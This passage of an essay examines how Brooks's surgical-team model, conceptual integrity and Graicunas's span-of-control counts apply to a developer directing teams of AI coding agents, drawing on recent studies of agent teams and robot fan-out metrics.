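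The difficulties already described explain much of the change. Chiefs were scarce, one team could handle only a modest project, and companies could adopt the library and structured programming without reorganising their staff. Technology also removed some of the supporting jobs. Baker's librarian punched cards and filed printed listings, which programmers of the time typically did themselves. Baker already saw that interactive terminals were changing the librarian's job, but he did not know how programmers and librarians should divide the work once programmers could type in their own changes.

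The program library lasted much longer than the librarian's job. EDP Analyzer (1977), a trade newsletter, described a library that kept programs, test data, results and the history of the code in one place, and that programmers in some companies could consult from terminals. Version-control software does the same today, and programmers record their own changes in it. They also now routinely add small pieces to a system that always runs.

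Code review survived in a more equal form. In the newspaper trial, the chief programmer had overall technical responsibility, and the division's later rules required the chief and backup to read everything the others wrote. On its second chief programmer team project, the division developed the structured walk-through, a meeting in which programmers explain their design or code to reviewers who have studied it beforehand. The reviewers look for errors and leave the author to correct them. Reviewers could include the chief, other programmers and someone from the group that would test the program. Baker noted that each reviewer could expect to be reviewed before long.

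## Who takes the chief programmer's place in a team of agents

Mills's team was hard to staff, but a developer can now give most of the supporting jobs to agents for the price of the tokens. The developer can remain the surgeon, keep the design and let agents write the code, or hand over both. Brooks wanted a surgeon mainly to preserve conceptual integrity, so the choice depends on how good his argument for conceptual integrity is and how each arrangement affects it.

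### Why Brooks wanted so few designers

The argument has four steps:

1. A programming system exists to make a computer easier to use.
2. A new feature helps only if it saves users more time than they spend learning it, remembering it and looking it up. The test of a design is therefore how much it does for the number of ideas a user has to learn.
3. Users have the least to learn when every part follows the same ideas, down to similar syntax for similar operations.
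4. One set of ideas has to come from one mind, or from a very few minds that agree.

Brooks concluded that a designer should leave out a good feature if it does not fit the rest of the system. The builders of OS/360 admired their system for doing more than any other, while the builders of a time-sharing system for the PDP-10 admired theirs for its simplicity. Brooks thought each group had reached only half of the goal.

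The fourth step is the weakest, and some of Brooks's own examples suggest a milder version of it. He praised the cathedral at Reims, which is coherent because eight generations of builders followed one man's plan and each gave up some of their own ideas, even though he did not live to supervise the later builders. The manual for the System/360 hardware contained the ideas of about ten men, but only two people wrote it. Brooks explained that a writer has to make many small choices that nobody would bother to debate, such as which status code the machine sets after each operation. The choice itself often matters little, as long as the writer makes it the same way throughout. Many people can therefore contribute ideas, provided that very few settle the details.

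Brooks's main evidence from software is the decision to let 150 programmers write the specifications of OS/360, which he estimated added a year to debugging. He regretted rejecting the alternative, a team of ten architects, so the case favours few designers over many but does not show that there should be only one. His estimate also covers only a single project. He had seen a small group of architects succeed on the Stretch computer and the System/360 hardware, but the System/360 architects had enough time and as much political weight as the people building the machines, and he called both advantages almost unprecedented.

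Large systems still need many people, so Brooks proposed the surgical team and a strict division between architects, who specify what users see, and implementers, who decide how to provide it. Developers who work with agents have revived both ideas, and some have put an agent in charge.

| Arrangement | Who writes the code | Who knows all the code | Who settles disagreements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person as surgeon, agents as assistants | The person writes the core | The person, at least for the core | The person |
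| Person as architect, agents as implementers | Agents | Often nobody | The person, if the conflict comes to light |
| Agent as surgeon, person as client | Agents | The lead agent, as far as its context window allows | The lead agent, except about what the client wants |

### The person as surgeon

Litt (2025), in *Code like a surgeon*, applies Mills's idea to his own job designing user interface prototypes at the software company Notion. He still writes much of the core by hand, and when he uses AI there he wants quick feedback and close control. He gives agents the secondary tasks, such as writing a guide to the relevant code before he starts something big, fixing clearly specified bugs and drafting documentation. He also has them attempt large changes, and often treats the result as a sketch and discards it. Agents can do this work overnight because it doesn't matter much how long they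 take.

This arrangement keeps almost all the benefits Brooks described. The surgeon writes the core, so one person knows it and makes the small choices consistently. No assistant has a separate part of the program to defend. Baker reported that people resented the subordinate jobs, and using agents removes that problem. Litt says he would hate to give all the dull work to junior colleagues, whose careers need interesting tasks, but he doesn't worry about giving it to an agent.

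Agents fit some supporting roles better than others. A language model makes a good language lawyer, and McKinney now produces large amounts of code in Go, a language he has never written by hand. Agents are less suited to the copilot's role, which includes standing in for the surgeon. An agent can criticise a design well, but a new instance has to work out the design again from the code and notes. If the surgeon leaves, it has no access to any reasons the surgeon didn't write down.

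The arrangement is also slow, which was Brooks's objection to small teams. If secondary tasks take half of a programmer's week, delegating them all can at most double the speed of the core work. That may be enough for a prototype, but it would not produce an operating system on any reasonable schedule.

The programmer is therefore tempted to hand over the core as well. *A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software* (2026) cites an experiment by Balepur and colleagues in which coding agents helped participants complete an initial task but left them understanding the code less well. Most of the advantage disappeared when participants had to extend the program without an agent. The second task was harsher than ordinary work, where the agent would still be available, but the result suggests that part of the speed comes from skipping the learning a surgeon would have done along the way.

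### The person as architect

Many developers have already handed the core code over to AI agents. *Prompt Driven Development with Claude Code* (2026) describes how a developer built a framework for text-based user interfaces in the Ring programming language. It calls the developer the architect and the model the implementer. Over 107 logged prompts, the developer set constraints (people using the framework should not have to write loops), made the larger design decisions and corrected mistakes about how the program should behave. Claude Code often produced hundreds of lines per prompt. *Re-opening open-source science through AI assisted development* (2025) proposes a similar division for scientific software. The human architect breaks the project into modules and creates the reference tests, expensive models help to plan and review, and cheaper ones write the code. The designer Matt Webb,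 quoted on Willison's blog (2026), says he looks at code less than ever and thinks about architecture more than ever.

In a team of agents, the person in the chief programmer's place manages the work instead of writing the code. The publisher IT Revolution lists the duties of a developer with several agents as running tasks in parallel, merging the agents' work, resolving conflicts, setting coding standards and preparing a workspace and instructions for each new agent. Most of these match the work Brooks gave to a project's producer, who divides the job, finds the resources and keeps the schedule. A separate role, the technical director, conceives the design. Brooks thought one person could do both jobs only on a very small team, of perhaps three to six programmers, because on a larger project each is full-time work. He also thought technical directors could not delegate their duties without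 harming the design's conceptual integrity. On that reasoning, a person with many agents should hand over the merging and scheduling before any of the design.

This arrangement follows Brooks's division between architecture and implementation, but no one stays responsible for each part of the code. Brooks wanted the architect to suggest methods to the implementers, not dictate them. On the project of 200 people, each part would still have had a surgeon who knew all of its code and kept it coherent. An agent works on a part for one session, and the next change goes to an instance that has never seen the code. The bloated code that troubles McKinney comes largely from this lack of continuity. A user may notice nothing wrong, but each new change has to fit into code that no one has kept coherent. A director who follows Brooks's advice and leaves the implementation to the agents therefore gives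 up more control than Brooks's architect did.

Developers try to supply the missing continuity with context files, written instructions that an agent loads at the start of each session. Agents could then work like the later builders at Reims, who followed a plan they had not made. In *Does the Agent's Map Match the Territory?*, Ghimire and Damian (2026) compared such files with the code in 3,346 open source projects and found that most references to folders and files were accurate. About 5 per cent of the 41,090 references pointed to something that could not be found, but they estimate that only 2.2 per cent were real errors, compared with 3.5 per cent in the projects' README files, which people write for other people.

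The rules about design were less reliable. Ghimire and Damian found 184 rules about which parts of a program may use which others, for example that code running in the browser must never use code from the server. In 33 cases (18 per cent) the program already broke the rule when somebody wrote it, and nearly all of those violations remained. These rules describe the architecture a team wants, so an agent that reads a rule the code breaks, and then opens the code, has two contradictory guides to the design, and the code is often longer. The sample of rules is small for so many projects, and with only 14 new violations in 7,480 commits, it is too small to show whether agents break the rules more often than people do.

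An architect can settle only the disagreements they know about. On System/360, the architects and the implementers' representatives met for half a day every week, and the chief architect decided whatever they could not agree on. Brooks also encouraged implementers who were puzzled by the specification to telephone the architect instead of guessing, and the project sent everyone a weekly log of the answers. An agent that finds a gap in its instructions may fill it without asking. Ghimire and Damian cite Konrad and colleagues, who argue that agents already make architectural decisions that nobody reviews.

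Agents make one of Brooks's remedies for flaws in a specification much cheaper. When a company builds only one machine from a manual and the two disagree, people usually change the manual because that is quicker. Brooks advised building at least two implementations of a new programming language from the same definition, since differences between them force people to correct the definition. A director could have two agents implement one specification and look for differences in how the results behave. Two different models would probably reveal more than two copies of one.

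Some people deny that anyone needs to know all the code. In *Cognitive Debt and the Future of Programming*, Haldar responds to a 1985 essay by the computer scientist Peter Naur, who argued that the essential part of a program is its programmers' understanding of why it has its present form and how it could change. Naur called this understanding the program's theory, and thought that a program nobody understands is dead even if it still runs. Haldar replies that a theory has to be small enough to fit in a head, and that programmers have always managed this by forgetting the layers below, such as the machine code that a compiler produces, which nobody inspects. He thinks that for some kinds of software the specification can already be the lasting document, with the code regenerated when needed, but he concedes that this is not yet true in most cases.

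Litt (2026), in *Understanding is the new bottleneck*, argues that people would still have a reason to understand the code even if agents stopped making mistakes. A project consists of many rounds of changes, and a person who does not know how the program works has fewer ideas about what to do next. He asks agents for an illustrated explanation of each change and a five-question quiz, and does not send code to colleagues until he can pass. This restores some of the surgeon's knowledge but slows the work to the speed at which he can learn. Haldar and Litt disagree less than they seem to, because neither wants a person to remember every line. They differ over whether agents' code is reliable enough for people to ignore, and the answer may well be different for a small internal tool than for a database.

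### An agent as surgeon

In the main project described in *A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software*, the human operator did not act as architect either. She had no formal training in software engineering and used a coding agent as the main developer of a healthcare platform, now in production, that she could not have built alone. Brooks described an architect as the user's representative, who applies professional knowledge purely in the user's interest, but this user relied on an AI agent for that knowledge. She could say what the platform should do and try it out, but she depended on automated checks and reviewing agents for much of what an experienced programmer would have judged directly.

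When a program fits in the context window, a single agent can see all of the code at once, which few members of a human team ever do, and can decide every detail without a meeting. On a larger program, several instances have to share the work, so Brooks's fourth step becomes important again.

Brooks wanted a design to come from one mind or a few that agree, and copies of one model agree more than most people do. This makes them poor checks on one another, but it might help them produce a uniform design. It probably does help with habits, such as how to name things or handle an error. It helps less with the small choices Brooks worried about, where several answers are equally good and the parts only have to match. Two copies may still choose differently if they have read different files, and neither will know that the other has already chosen. This may be why Carlini's agents kept writing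 functions that already existed, and why McKinney's sessions, which also mix models from several companies, produce contradictory plans.

### A surgical team made of agents

Wu, Liang and Hu (2026), in *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems*, built a team on Brooks's model in which even the surgeon is an agent. They first measured what happens when a team without that structure grows. They varied only the number of agents, from 1 to 32, and had each team develop eight web applications, including an online shop, a ticket-booking system and a birthday reminder. The agents had the roles of product manager, system architect, engineer and project manager, and all ran on a model from Moonshot AI.

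Wu and colleagues found that tokens per agent fell as the team grew and then rose again. The minimum was at eight agents for five of the applications, at six for ticket booking, and at 7.9 and 8.2 on the smoothed curves for the other two. Averages over three web frameworks gave similar results. Total tokens rose with every increase in team size. Wu and colleagues interpret the minimum as the most efficient team size, beyond which coordination outweighs the benefit of working in parallel.

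That interpretation needs more evidence, because tokens per agent do not measure progress. Suppose a job needs 64,000 tokens however many agents share it, and coordination adds 1,000 tokens times the square of the number of agents. One agent uses 65,000 tokens. Eight agents use 128,000, or 16,000 each, which is the lowest average for any team size. The average is therefore lowest when the team uses about twice as many tokens as a single agent on the same application. If all the agents worked at once and never waited for one another, tokens per agent would roughly track the time taken, and the team with the lowest average would be the fastest. But an engineer presumably needs the architect's design before starting, and Wu and colleagues recorded neither the time these teams took nor how much of each application worked. The match with Baker's limit of about eight people to a team looks like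 a coincidence, since his figure depended on supervision.

The Surgical Team Model, designed for the second study, has a coordinator agent that analyses the request, divides it into subtasks, assigns them to specialists and combines the results. The specialists may handle architecture, coding, testing, documentation or deployment. They communicate mostly through the coordinator and contact one another only when their parts depend on each other. The number of communication links therefore grows in proportion to the size of the team, not to the number of pairs of agents.

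Wu and colleagues compared the Surgical Team Model with MetaGPT and Claude Code on five web applications. MetaGPT gives agents the roles of a software company, and they pass documents down a line from product manager to tester (*Agentic Large Language Models*, 2026). Claude Code served as the example of a single coding agent. The completion rate is the share of the required functions that worked. The table gives the averages, and the Surgical Team Model appears twice because its results differ between the two comparisons.

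| Average per application | MetaGPT | Surgical team, compared with MetaGPT | Claude Code | Surgical team, compared with Claude Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Completion rate | 51% | 84% | 82.0% | 85.7% |
| Agent calls | 15 | 10 | 7.6 | 7.6 |
| Working lines of code | 143 | 386 | 765 | 697 |
| Tokens | 1,896 | 7,637 | 7,280 | 7,437 |
| Time in seconds | 23.5 | 136.0 | 159.7 | 214.5 |

The surgical team scored far higher than MetaGPT, but it also used four times as many tokens and took almost six times as long. MetaGPT produced so little code that its low score may reflect how little it attempted as much as how it organised its agents.

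The surgical team's 3.7-point lead over Claude Code could easily be chance. It did better on three applications, tied on one and was 0.3 points behind on another, but its own completion rates for the same five applications differed by 1 to 22 points between the two comparisons (equipment borrowing went from 78 to 100 per cent). Most of its extra running time came from the inventory application, which took it 463 seconds against Claude Code's 225. On the other four, it was only about 6 per cent slower. The inventory figures also probably contain an error, because both systems supposedly used exactly 1,174 tokens to write 861 and 1,070 lines of working code, and a line normally takes about ten tokens.

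The tasks were also small for a test of Brooks's idea. None of the applications exceeded about 1,100 lines, which one agent can keep in view all at once, so there was little incoherence for a surgeon to prevent. Wu and colleagues counted working functions and lines of code, neither of which measures whether a design is coherent. The second study used an older and weaker model, moonshot-v1-8k, apparently for Claude Code as well, so its results are little evidence about Anthropic's own models. Because the model changed, the first study's eight-agent result also does not carry over to the second.

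The Surgical Team Model also differs from Brooks's team in a more basic way. Brooks's surgeon designed and coded the program himself, whereas Wu and colleagues' coordinator gives the coding to specialists and may give the architecture to one as well. The coordinator is therefore an orchestrator with an orderly communication pattern. This may well be a good way to organise agents, but the study does not test whether having a single designer improves the result.

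### Is coherence now the scarce thing?

Several experienced developers think agents have made Brooks's argument more important. Fowler (2026), in *Mythical Man Month*, calls conceptual integrity perhaps the most enduring lesson he took from the book. Willison (2026), in *Conceptual integrity and counting lines of code*, says it is much harder to maintain with coding agents, because a developer can see a feature working five minutes after thinking of it. He recalls that programmers used to drop many odd ideas because each would have taken a week. He and his interviewer compared the result to the Winchester Mystery House, a Californian mansion whose owner kept adding rooms for decades.

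Brooks warned that the second system a person designs is the most dangerous, because the designer tends to add every embellishment left out of the first. OS/360, for example, permanently reserved 26 bytes of memory for handling 31 December in leap years, which he thought the machine's operator could have done. He advised deciding in advance the maximum number of bytes and microseconds each small function is worth. The effort of writing a feature used to prevent some of these additions, but agents have nearly removed it. A director could now set a similar budget, perhaps in lines of code, since every later agent has to work around what earlier ones added.

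McKinney makes the fullest case that design is now the limiting factor. He uses the distinction in Brooks's *No Silver Bullet* (1986) between essential complexity, which belongs to the problem itself, and accidental complexity, which comes from the tools and methods people use to solve it. McKinney finds agents very good at dealing with accidental complexity, for example by tidying code or writing tests, but says they cannot reliably tell it from the essential kind. They create new accidental complexity by proposing elaborate solutions where simple ones would do and adding defensive code that is rarely needed. At Posit, which makes the code editor Positron, he and his colleagues have seen agents struggle much more in programs of over a million lines. He concludes that the developers who do best will be those who can keep a project's conceptual model in mind and refuse most new features.

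McKinney admits that he may be trying to justify his own continued relevance. He also limits the claim to the hardest one per cent or so of development, and expects the typical software consulting firm to lose its business. He bases the claim on his experience with large programs and made no comparison with human teams. Large human projects also become bloated, and Brooks complained that most programming systems were less coherent than cathedrals that took centuries to build.

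One reply is that a capable enough model could keep the design coherent itself. Brooks's four steps don't require the designer to be human. An agent with the whole program in view, good notes and instructions to refuse features that do not fit would meet his condition better than 150 programmers did. Ghimire and Damian cite some evidence for this. In one experiment, an architecture document made a model's code conform better to the intended design, and a study by Larsen and Moghaddam found no change in the number of architectural smells (signs of poor structure) after Java projects adopted agents.

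Other studies they cite point the opposite way. In long tasks with many rounds of changes, the structure of agents' code deteriorated faster than that of people's code. When researchers added structural requirements to a task, such as a fixed division into layers, the share of tests that agents passed fell by 27 percentage points on average. One study, which bears directly on the reply, found that more capable models tended to write code that was more bloated and more coupled, meaning that a change to one part forces changes elsewhere. Detailed instructions did not prevent this. These findings count against assuming that coherence will improve automatically as models get better at making programs work, though a new generation of models could reverse them.

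A more direct test would have agents maintain one program through several hundred changes, over many separate sessions, and record whether each change takes more tokens and breaks more features than the last. McKinney's experience suggests that it would, at least once the program passes 100,000 lines. Researchers could repeat the same changes with a human architect approving each design, and see whether this saves enough tokens and prevents enough broken features to justify the architect's time. They would also need to watch new users learn both versions, since Brooks wanted a program to follow one set of ideas for the sake of its users.

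## Graicunas's count of relationships and the span of control

An architect who approves every agent's design has to keep track of all the agents. Graicunas's count of a superior's relationships is correct, but his limit of four or five subordinates doesn't follow from it. The exceptions he allowed are more useful to someone directing agents than the limit.

### Three kinds of relationship

With Dick and Harry as his subordinates, Tom has six relationships to attend to:

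- Two direct single relationships, Tom with Dick and Tom with Harry.
- Two direct group relationships, Tom with Dick while Harry is present and Tom with Harry while Dick is present. Graicunas included these because people behave differently in company.
- Two cross relationships, Dick's with Harry and Harry's with Dick.

A superior with n subordinates has one direct single relationship with each, and each subordinate has a cross relationship with each of the n-1 others. The group relationships grow fastest. Tom may deal with Dick in the company of any selection of Dick's colleagues, and n-1 colleagues allow 2^(n-1) selections. One of these is the empty selection, which is the direct single relationship again, so 2^(n-1) - 1 remain. Adding the three kinds together and multiplying by n gives a total of

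n(2^(n-1) + n - 1),

which Graicunas wrote as n(2^n/2 + n - 1). With four subordinates, each accounts for one single, three cross and seven group relationships, so the total is 4 × 11 = 44.

Graicunas also offered a smaller count, in which each pair and each group counts only once. Its total is 2^n + n(n-1)/2 - 1.

| Subordinates | Direct single | Cross | Direct group | Total | Total on the smaller count |
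|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 6 | 4 |
| 3 | 3 | 6 | 9 | 18 | 10 |
| 4 | 4 | 12 | 28 | 44 | 21 |
| 5 | 5 | 20 | 75 | 100 | 41 |
| 6 | 6 | 30 | 186 | 222 | 78 |
| 10 | 10 | 90 | 5,110 | 5,210 | 1,068 |

Graicunas used the larger count to warn executives against taking on a fifth subordinate. The fifth brings 20 relationships and adds nine to each of the other four, so the total rises from 44 to 100. He described this as 127 per cent more complexity in return for 20 per cent more working capacity. Going from four subordinates to five is a gain of 25 per cent, and Urwick used that figure when he retold the argument, according to Rogers's *Span of Control* (1972), a paper for the US Army War College. Graicunas may have reached 20 per cent by counting the superior as a worker, so that the unit grows from five people to six.

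### Where the limit of five comes from

Graicunas's count gives no particular reason to stop at four subordinates. A third subordinate raises the total number of relationships by 200 per cent, a fourth by 144 per cent, a fifth by 127 per cent and a sixth by 122 per cent. But each addition raises the team's capacity by a smaller percentage than the last, so the trade-off worsens steadily, with no sudden change at five.

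Graicunas turned the count into a limit by assuming that one supervisor can watch at most 12 cross relationships and 28 direct group relationships, which are exactly the figures for four subordinates. He gave no measurement or observation to support these maximums. The limit of four therefore restates his assumption, which doesn't explain why he sometimes allowed five subordinates, since that would mean watching 20 cross and 75 direct group relationships.

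Graicunas did have some evidence from psychology that most people can repeat back no more than about six digits after hearing them once. But if each relationship took up one of six places in Tom's attention, he would have no room for a third subordinate. Graicunas also quoted the British general Sir Ian Hamilton, who thought that a man with two subordinates would not have enough to do, that three would keep him fairly busy and that six would give most bosses a ten-hour day. Hamilton based his estimate on experience, without counting relationships.

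The count also assumes that every relationship occurs and that all are equally demanding. Graicunas admitted that he could not weigh one kind against another, and thought it safest to include everything. With ten subordinates, group relationships make up 98 per cent of the total. Ten people can form 1,013 different groups of two or more, so a superior who met a different group every working day would need about four years to meet them all. Without group relationships, the total for n subordinates is n², and adding a fifth subordinate raises it from 16 to 25, or by 56 per cent.

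Nelson (1966), in *Management Theory and the Economic Size of Organizations*, gave an example of relationships that hardly matter. A life insurance company's actuary may deal with the controller every day but rarely with the director of agencies, though all three report to the same executive. He added that the formula omits interactions among three or more subordinates without their superior. In his view, what matters is how often relationships need the manager's attention and how much each one needs. Still, he thought it hard to escape the principle that the potential for inefficiency grows geometrically. It is easier to escape than he suggested, because the geometric growth comes entirely from the groups, and most of them never meet.

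### Subordinates whose work does not touch

Graicunas illustrated his exemption for unconnected work with a British infantry division in the First World War, whose general had six direct subordinates. Three of them commanded similar infantry brigades and had no regular cross relationships. If the brigade commanders' work was unconnected to anyone else's, each added only one relationship to the 18 created by the other three subordinates, for a total of 21 instead of 222. Graicunas thought a head office could supervise scattered branches for the same reason.

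He expected the exemption to apply most often at the bottom of an organisation, where each worker has a separate task. *V.A. Graicunas and the Span of Control* (*Academy of Management Journal*, 1974) accepts that the principle doesn't apply to the lowest level of supervision, where workers repeat one operation and managers control them by individual output figures, but attributes disasters elsewhere in business to ignoring it. The mathematical model in *Calibrating Coupling for Collaboration with Kuramoto* (2023) also allows a wider span than Graicunas did, because its leader manages the subordinates but not their dealings with one another.

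Graicunas's two counts are different ways of counting the same relationships, so the smaller count is separate from this exemption. Nickols (2012) presents the smaller count as the formula for subordinates whose work is independent, which would still give ten of them 1,068 relationships. If their work is independent, no cross relationships need watching and the superior has no reason to deal with them in groups, so ten subordinates make ten relationships.

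### Simon's attack and Urwick's defence

The political scientist Herbert Simon (1946) argued in *The Proverbs of Administration* that the rule about narrow spans was no better than a proverb. Proverbs come in contradictory pairs, such as "Look before you leap" and "He who hesitates is lost", so one can always find a proverb to justify a decision. Simon argued that the opposite rule, to keep the number of levels in an organisation as small as possible, is equally plausible. Narrow spans require more levels. In a diagram of Nelson's, 81 workers need one executive if they all report to one person, ten executives in two levels if the span is nine, and 40 in four levels if it is three. Two workers in different branches of a tall organisation have to pass a question up to their common superior and wait for the answer to come down.

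Simon illustrated the conflict with two proposals for a small health department. The first starts from a department where all eleven employees report to the health officer, who is overloaded with details such as clinic treatments. It puts a medical officer, a chief inspector and a head nurse in charge of the others. The second starts from a department that already has these supervisors, whose reviews cause delay. It abolishes the posts of chief inspector and head nurse, so that nine people report directly to the health officer. Each proposal sounds sensible, and Simon said that the principles offer no way to choose between them.

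Graicunas's exemption does offer one. The second proposal rests on the claim that the nine employees need little coordination apart from their work schedules, which a secretary can handle. If that is true, their cross relationships hardly matter and the wider span should work. If the nurses and inspectors constantly have to settle cases together, the first proposal is better. The choice then depends on how much the employees need to coordinate, which somebody could check.

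Simon also complained that advocates of narrow spans had suggested three, five and even eleven without explaining how they chose these numbers. His chief target was Luther Gulick, whose name appears ten times in the article according to *An Inquiry into Herbert Simon's Arguments* (2013). He did not mention Graicunas in this passage. Graicunas had tried to explain his number, but his explanation assumed how much a supervisor could watch, so the complaint applies to him too. Simon thought managers should keep the principles but weigh them against one another, as an architect weighs closet space against a larger living room.

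Urwick defended the limit in *Harvard Business Review* in 1956, setting it at five or at most six subordinates "whose work interlocks". According to Nickols, he accepted that wide spans shorten the chain of command, reduce the cost of management and push authority downwards, but argued that the confusion and indecision they cause often cost more. Rogers recounts Urwick's answer to an apparent counterexample, the retailer Sears, Roebuck, where 100 buyers reported to one manager. The manager shared the supervision with four assistants, so each of the five had about 20 buyers. Each buyer handled a particular range of goods, and their responsibilities did not overlap.

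Restricting Urwick's principle to interlocking work makes it much more plausible than a flat limit, but also hard to refute. Whenever a manager copes with twenty subordinates, a defender can conclude that their work did not interlock. A fair test would establish beforehand how closely the work interlocks. *Supervisory Span, Relational Coordination and Flight Departure Performance* comes fairly close, because airline staff clearly have to fit their work together to get a flight away on time. It reports that supervisors with smaller spans achieved better coordination among their subordinates, which improved performance.

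### What companies do

Company presidents have long exceeded the limit. Rogers reproduces a 1951 survey by the American Management Association, in which only 17 of 100 large companies had five or fewer people reporting to the president. In 55 companies, nine or more did, and one president had 24. On Graicunas's larger count, that president had over 200 million relationships to attend to. Graicunas expected interaction to be greatest at the top, where subordinates run major divisions of the business, so these companies are a harder case for his argument than the Sears buyers. However, the survey did not measure how well the presidents coped.

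Sears widened some spans on purpose. Its president had 13 regional vice-presidents, more than he could supervise closely, so they had to take responsibility themselves. They had full authority over everything except purchasing. Some store managers still preferred narrow spans and appointed supervisors between themselves and their staff. Sears moved these managers to stores with wide spans, hoping they would keep them, but they added the layers again. Managers whom Sears moved from wide-span stores to narrow-span ones removed the layers they found. A span can therefore reflect the manager's temperament as well as the work.

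Lockheed's missile and space division replaced the single number with a scoring system. Its analysts chose seven factors:

- how similar the subordinates' functions are
- how close together they work
- how complex the functions are
- how much direction the subordinates need
- how much effort coordination takes
- how much planning the job requires
- how much help the manager has from assistants and staff

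Each of the first six factors added points, more for a heavier burden, and help from assistants reduced the total by a percentage. The recommended span for a middle manager was four or five subordinates at 40 to 42 points, five to eight at 31 to 33, and eight to eleven at 22 to 24. First-line supervisors could have about twice as many. Graicunas's argument rests entirely on coordination, which is only one of the seven factors. Lockheed used the system sparingly, and it widened the span every time, but Rogers gives no evidence on whether the managers then did their jobs better.

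American managers had an average of 12.1 people reporting to them in 2025, up from 10.9 in 2024, according to Gallup figures reported in Harter's *Span of Control*. A few very large teams pull this average up. The median is five or six, 37 per cent of managers have fewer than five reports, and 13 per cent have 25 or more. Meta has a new AI engineering division with 50 employees per manager, according to Lichtenberg's *The megamanager era* (2026).

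A median of five or six matches Urwick's limit, but it is weak evidence for his reasoning, because a manager may have five subordinates only because a shop needs five people. Nearly all the managers Gallup surveyed also do work of their own, which takes a median of 40 per cent of their time. Those who spend more time on it than that tend to lead smaller teams. According to Citizendium's *Span of control*, the Incident Command System, which emergency services use to manage fires, rescues and similar incidents, assumes a span of five. In these incidents the work changes quickly and the crews depend on one another, as in the conditions Graicunas had in mind.

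### Ten agents

Graicunas's three kinds of relationship apply to agents to different degrees. Direct single relationships remain because the director has to give every agent a task and judge its result. *OrchVis* (2025), a paper on tools for supervising agents, cites research showing that the effort of directing agents individually grows at least in proportion to their number. Proportional growth is much slower than the growth in Graicunas's total.

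Cross relationships mean something different for agents. Two agents that have never exchanged a message have no opinions of each other, but their work may still conflict. For example, one agent might store prices in dollars while another writes code that reads them as cents. The director has to keep this relationship in mind, just as Tom has to remember that Dick distrusts Harry. Tom can only guess what Dick thinks, but conflicts between agents are visible in their work, and ordinary software can list the files that two agents have both changed. That list would miss the disagreement about dollars and cents if the agents changed no file in common.

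Direct group relationships hardly exist when each agent works in its own session, because an agent cannot behave differently in front of a colleague whose messages it never receives. They return when agents share a conversation, as in Bertalanič and Fortuna's debates, where a wrong majority could persuade an agent to abandon the right answer.

The number of relationships therefore depends much more on how the director divides the work than on how many agents there are. The table applies Graicunas's larger count separately to each group of agents whose work interacts, and gives the number of interacting pairs.

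| How ten agents work | Relationships for the director | Interacting pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Ten separate tasks | 10 | 0 |
| Seven separate tasks, and one job shared by three agents | 25 | 3 |
| Five jobs, each shared by two agents | 30 | 5 |
| Two jobs, each shared by five agents | 200 | 20 |
| One job shared by all ten | 5,210 | 45 |

A director may also move from the top of the table to the bottom without adding an agent. Carlini had 16 relationships to manage while his 16 agents repaired separate test failures. Once they were all working on the Linux kernel, the formula gives 524,528. His job had become harder, but the formula greatly overestimates how much, because a single test program let the agents work separately again.

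Lockheed's approach suits a director better than a fixed limit because it distinguishes between kinds of work. Agents on one project would score few points for distance, and an orchestrator would count as an assistant. The agents' need for direction would depend on their reliability. But Lockheed set its points for human middle managers in one company, so a director could borrow the factors but not the suggested spans. In the Google DeepMind paper *Intelligent AI Delegation*, Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) also expect the right span to depend on the task, with looser supervision for routine work. They give no number, and say that researchers still need to establish how many agents an expert can oversee without too much fatigue or too many errors.

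### Whose time the pairs take

In Brooks's account, each of ten workers coordinates with nine colleagues, while in Graicunas's one leader has to attend to all 45 pairs.

In the schedule model, with 100 worker-days of work and half a worker-day of coordination per pair, ten workers who shared the coordination finished in 12.25 days. If the leader does all of the coordination instead, the workers finish their own parts in ten days, but the leader needs 22.5 days.

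If the leader only coordinates, and can do so while the others work, the job takes as long as the workers or the leader need, whichever is longer. Seven workers need 14.3 days and their leader 10.5, while eight workers need 12.5 days and their leader 14. Eight is the best size for this team, compared with 20 when the workers coordinate among themselves, and the job takes 14 days instead of 9.75. The best size is roughly the cube root of 2W/c when the leader does the coordinating, and the square root when the workers do it. If coordinating each pair took a hundredth of the time, the best size would be ten times as large for the self-coordinating team but only about 4.6 times as large for the leader's team. The half day per pair is not a measured figure for agents, and this example leaves out Graicunas's group relationships, but coordination time that grows with the number of pairs limits a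 team more when one person does all the coordinating.

A director whose agents work in separate sessions is in the position of this leader, as McKinney was when faced with contradictory plans. The director can let the agents settle such conflicts themselves, but this brings back the communication burden Brooks described, and Mieczkowski and colleagues found that teams left to divide the work among themselves were typically slower than a single agent. An orchestrator can also manage the pairs of agents, but it adds another layer between the director and the work. In either case, dividing the job so that fewer pairs interact reduces the load on whoever coordinates them.

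Even if the work is divided perfectly, the manager still has one relationship with each agent. *AI as Coordination-Compressing Capital* (2026) uses an economic model to predict that AI will at first let managers supervise more subordinates, but that this growth will stop if each subordinate still needs a fixed amount of the manager's time for decisions. The paper has not yet tested the model on real companies.

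## How many agents one person's time allows

Graicunas counted a superior's relationships but not the time each one takes. Ten agents that each need a minute a day are easier to direct than three that stop every few minutes with a question. Researchers who studied people operating several robots at once measured how much time each robot needed, and their formula fits a person directing agents better than Graicunas's does.

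### Neglect time and interaction time

*Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions* (Olsen and Goodrich, 2003) describes a very simple robot that drives in whatever direction its operator sets until it meets a tree or a rock, then stops and waits. The operator can ignore it until it stops. Neglect time is how long a robot keeps working acceptably without attention, and interaction time is how long the operator must then attend to it before leaving it again. Olsen and Goodrich preferred the term "interaction effort" because most of the interaction is thinking, which is hard to time.

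Each robot therefore takes up a fraction of its operator's time, equal to interaction time / (interaction time + neglect time). Fan-out, the number of robots one person can keep usefully busy at once, is at most the inverse of that fraction:

fan-out = neglect time / interaction time + 1.

Suppose an agent works well for 30 minutes, and then the director spends 5 minutes reading the result and writing the next instructions. Each agent takes 5 minutes out of every 35, or a seventh of the director's time, so the director can keep seven agents going but has no time for anything else. A director who wants half the day for other work can run only three or four agents.

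The formula assumes that the robots' tasks are independent, an assumption that Crandall and Cummings (2007) state in their own study of robot teams. Graicunas also relaxed his limit for independent work. If the agents' work interacts, the director also has to compare each result with the others, so interaction time grows with the number of agents.

Directors who don't know their interaction time can calculate it. Olsen and Goodrich suggested giving an operator more robots than anyone could use and counting at intervals how many are working. If a director opens a dozen sessions and finds four working on average, and each runs for 30 minutes unattended, the formula gives an interaction time of 30 / (4 - 1), or 10 minutes. Olsen and Wood later calculated interaction effort from measurements in the same way in *Fan-out*.

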